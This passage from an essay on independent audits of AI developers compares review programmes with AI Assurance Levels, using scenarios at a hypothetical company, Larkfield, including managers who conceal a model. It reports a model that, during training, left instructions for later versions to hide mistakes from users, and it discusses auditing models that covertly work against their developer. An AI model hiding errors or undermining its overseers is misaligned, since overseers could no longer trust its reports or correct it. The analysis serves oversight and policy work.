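Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates with "very high uncertainty", but the estimates still show why many narrow audits are a poor substitute for a broad one. An AAL-1 audit covers one system, so auditing Larkfield's 8 public models separately would cost between $2.4 million and $4.8 million and would reveal almost nothing about its 12 internal models. An AAL-2 audit of several systems and the company's decision-making might cost as little as $1 million.

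### Where the two schemes do not line up

A minimal review and an AAL-1 audit are each the cheapest option in their scheme, but accountants conducting a minimal review read governance documents and never query a model, whereas specialists conducting an AAL-1 audit spend weeks testing a model and read only a few governance documents. The difference reflects the scope of the two papers, since reviewers can often use tickets to establish whether a company kept its promises, but they need to test its systems to judge whether they are safe.

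The intermediate programme resembles the organisational half of AAL-2 in its use of decision records and interviews, but it lacks the technical half. The comprehensive programme comes close to both halves of AAL-2. It falls short of AAL-3 because the company can withhold evidence and the reviewer comes only once a year. None of the three programmes would reliably catch a company that set out to deceive its reviewer.

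An assurance level also does not indicate what the company will do about the findings. Auditors could find serious failings at AAL-3 and the company could change nothing. Homewood and colleagues cover the company's response but not how much time the reviewer should have. A useful description of a review would therefore include both its assurance level and what the company has promised to delay.

### Larkfield's late tests

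Under the minimal programme, Larkfield invites an accounting firm to review it at a time that suits the company. The firm reads the officer's signed statement and the board minutes, both of which are wrong about the late tests, and grades Larkfield "compliant" with the sign-off rule. Larkfield then announces that an independent firm has reviewed its safety framework. The result is a false pass, and the access system still lets people in too early.

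Under the intermediate programme, the reviewer finds both lapses from the tickets and confirms them with an engineer, but only if the short list of controls includes the order of testing and access. If Larkfield has named testing before use as a key area, it must fix the access system before it deploys another model.

A comprehensive reviewer finds the same two lapses. Specialists can also test the two models to judge how dangerous the early access was. These tests help establish how serious the lapses were, but they don't reveal any others.

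AAL-1 auditors would probably examine Larkfield's public chatbot and miss both lapses. AAL-2 auditors would find them if their sample of decision records included the two models.

### Careless staff with tidy records

Suppose instead that Larkfield's staff filled in every form completely and honestly and closed every ticket in the right order, but the testers forgot to switch off the safety filter for 6 of the 20 models. The filter blocked the biology questions, and the software counted each blocked question as a wrong answer. The low scores made those models look harmless.

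A reviewer in a minimal programme cannot notice the problem. A reviewer in an intermediate programme will find nothing wrong with the tickets, and will discover the problem only if someone from the evaluation firm asks about the test settings. This is a good reason to include an evaluation firm even when it cannot query the models.

Comprehensive reviewers and AAL-2 auditors can rerun the tests. If they pick 5 of the 20 models at random, they have about an 87% chance of including at least one of the six. With the filter off, that model's score will rise sharply, and they will want to know why.

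AAL-1 auditors who examine one model at random have only a 30% chance of picking an affected one. If they pick one, their own tests should show that it has far more knowledge than Larkfield's score indicates. A short technical audit can therefore expose a mistake that a careful reading of the paperwork would miss.

### A model that managers conceal

In the hardest case, Larkfield's records for 20 models are perfect, but its managers train a twenty-first, leave it off the list and record its computing use under another project. They tell the small team that uses it to say nothing.

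A minimal reviewer will report full compliance. An intermediate reviewer will also report full compliance unless an employee speaks up. A comprehensive reviewer might notice a trace of the model in the logs, but Larkfield can choose which logs to share. AAL-2 auditors see some records of computing use, but Brundage and colleagues list undisclosed training runs among the things these auditors cannot detect.

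AAL-3 auditors try to account for nearly all the company's computing power. Suppose Larkfield's chips provide 100 million hours of computing a year and the auditors can explain the total to within 2 million hours. They would notice a hidden training run of 9 million hours but could miss one of 1 million, which is within the margin of error. Managers who falsified the monitoring data could hide the larger run too. At AAL-4, tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers would make such deception much harder.

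| Review | Two late tests | Six tests with the filter on | Concealed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Intermediate | Found | Found only if someone asks about settings | Found only if an employee talks |
| Comprehensive | Found | Probably found | Probably missed |
| AAL-1 | Probably missed | Found only if the audited model is affected | Missed |
| AAL-2 | Found if sampled | Probably found | Probably missed |
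| AAL-3 | Found | Found | Found if the training run is large and the records are genuine |
| AAL-4 | Found | Found | Very probably found |

Moving from the minimal to the intermediate programme brings the greatest improvement if the company is basically honest. Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 offer much protection against a dishonest company, and neither was feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

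### The 2026 arrangements on the assurance scale

The ratings below are a judgement based on the published terms. They do not come from Brundage and colleagues, the companies or the evaluators.

| Arrangement | Nearest level | Main reason it is not higher |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | AAL-2 | Customer data and model architecture are off limits |
| Apollo at OpenAI | AAL-2, for four claims only | OpenAI approves the materials and the staff |
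| METR at OpenAI | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | It covers one training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | AAL-1 | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | AAL-1 | It covers one chapter of a risk report |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | None | It is mostly expert help |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the most advanced. In some ways it goes beyond AAL-2, since METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. But an assurance level describes the evidence behind a particular conclusion, so if METR spent a week on one question and three months on another, its answers would deserve different ratings even with the same access.

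Apollo's four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes, all concern whether OpenAI's models covertly work against the company. OpenAI has reason to check, because it had earlier found that its GPT-5.6 Sol model, during training, left instructions for later versions to hide mistakes from users, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, a Russian news report. However, looking for deception by models would not necessarily reveal deception by managers. Apollo could complete its work perfectly without learning that OpenAI had left a model off the list.

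Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become achievable in early to mid 2026. Partial versions arrived in the autumn, but these were still a clear advance on the AAL-1 work they considered the industry's best in January.

### Who pays the reviewer

AI evaluators are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that "to a degree, the problem, as always, is money." Anthropic requires its evaluators to have expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, while nonprofits in its planned pilots would use their own money.

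Brundage and colleagues describe the conflict of interest that can arise when a reviewer has other business with its client. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen had a lot of income to lose and sometimes audited work it had helped to design. A similar conflict could arise in the intermediate and comprehensive programmes, where a company may hire a professional firm to write its controls, so Larkfield should have a different firm test them.

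In other industries, auditors may have to limit how much of their income comes from one client, typically to 10% or 15% of annual fees. A firm that charged $1 million for an AAL-2 audit would need total fees of about $7 million to $10 million a year. Few specialist evaluators could meet that standard, and Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a looser one. They would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than that company to pay for the audit.

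Insurers could pay for reviews, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk. But they have a stake only in losses they have agreed to cover, and some already exclude harm caused by AI. Other options include a public fund, a levy on the industry and payments from business customers. Brundage and colleagues did not choose between these options, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that selects and pays the assessors. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. At the prices above, $10 million would pay for up to ten AAL-2 audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would move to another company after a set period. This rotation would limit close ties between assessors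 and companies, but it could conflict with the multi-year engagements that AAL-3 needs. The plan relies on companies continuing to contribute after a critical report, so a compulsory levy would be more secure.

### The comparison with credit ratings

In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares AI auditors with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid the agencies to rate the bundles. If an employee at one agency thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more lenient competitor. The government certified the agencies, but they lost business immediately by refusing a top rating, while any penalty for an inaccurate rating was years away and too small to threaten them.

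Scholl criticises a plan to license private bodies to certify developers, who would receive some protection from lawsuits in return. The same incentives exist when a developer volunteers for a review and chooses who conducts it. The criticism applies most strongly to the minimal programme, in which the company chooses the firm and the date, restricts the evidence to governance documents, and takes public credit for having been reviewed.

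A minimal review can still help the company. It may reveal that nobody knows who can stop a release, and it gets staff used to dealing with outsiders. But the company can get these benefits without announcing anything, an option that Homewood and colleagues list. They object that this gives outsiders no assurance, although a minimal review can provide very little anyway. A company should therefore either keep the review private and use it as practice, or publish exactly what the reviewer read and what they could not check.

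Assigning reviewers at random would stop companies from choosing lenient ones. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. That loss seems small, because he expects paying clients to reward speed and low prices. A fund that chose reviewers for the quality of their past work could preserve competition while rewarding thoroughness.

Someone would have to measure that quality. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body that could inspect audits, have another auditor repeat some of them, and withdraw credentials. The penalties would have to be large enough to matter. Scholl points out that accountants for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a $745,000 fine, less than the estimated price of one AAL-2 audit.

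### The shortage of reviewers

The more demanding programmes may need more experts than the field has. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety assessment of frontier AI. METR had about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo about 15 to 20. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. If Apollo has not grown since, its six-person team at OpenAI is 30% to 40% of its staff.

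Money alone may not solve the problem quickly. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the funds it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Miles Brundage's nonprofit, AVERI, which campaigns for independent audits, had raised $7.5 million by January and wanted $13 million to support 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

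METR's six-person team probably cannot assess everything Anthropic does. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's documents, and he notes that large banks get bigger teams of examiners with decades of established practice. Six people can still answer narrower questions well. For example, one person could check the test dates of all Larkfield's models in two weeks.

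By a rough calculation, the shortage of reviewers would begin to matter if companies commissioned full AAL-2 audits every year. Apollo's project needs six people for four months, or two years of one person's work. If all twelve companies that had safety frameworks in May 2025 commissioned a project of that size every year, they would need 24 full-time reviewers. But Apollo's project covers only four claims. If a full AAL-2 audit took five times as much work, the twelve companies would need 120 reviewers, a large share of the field. Thirty permanent reviewers at each company, perhaps a modest team for AAL-3, would require 360.

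Accounting firms could trace approvals and tickets, so that the few specialists could concentrate on the models. Brundage and colleagues also want accreditation and extra training for academic researchers, who could do audits alongside their normal work. They worry that small auditors will refuse the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits, and suggest carefully limited legal protection for those who follow good practice. They think the field could probably provide the lower assurance levels widely, but not the highest ones. The shortage is therefore a good reason to reserve demanding audits for the most advanced developers, but it does not justify giving those developers only a minimal review.

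### When to move to a more demanding review

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These could include, for example, any company that has produced a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. Together with the programmes of Homewood and colleagues, these recommendations suggest the following path.

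| Step | Review | What should trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A minimal review as a private rehearsal | The company adopts a safety framework |
| 2 | The intermediate programme every year, with an AAL-1 audit of the most capable model | Staff or customers begin using a frontier model |
| 3 | The comprehensive programme at AAL-2 | The company comes within three months of the state of the art, a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold, or a reviewer finds a repeated lapse |
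| 4 | AAL-3, starting with pilots | Concealment would be hard to detect and could lead to a catastrophe |
| 5 | AAL-4 | Governments need proof that would withstand deliberate cheating, for example under an international agreement |

A company that immediately qualifies for a later step should skip the earlier ones. Anthropic and OpenAI already meet the conditions for AAL-2, and OpenAI's classification of Astra as Critical for cybersecurity would be enough by itself. Larkfield would also qualify for AAL-2 because its August lapse repeated the one in February.

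The company should write the triggers into its framework in advance. If it waits until after a bad review, its managers will have to decide whether to invite closer scrutiny when they least want it. Customers and insurers could add pressure. According to The Decoder, Brundage expects insurers to demand independent evaluations before they cover businesses that rely heavily on AI. The law provides a weaker incentive, since the maximum fine in Illinois for a first violation is $1 million, about the same as the lowest cost estimate for an AAL-2 audit.

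Evidence that managers are hiding something calls for a different response from evidence of carelessness. Larkfield's managers could end a voluntary review as soon as the auditors asked about the missing model. The auditors would therefore need a way to report their suspicion to an authority that can demand access without the company's consent, as the European Commission can for models on the EU market.
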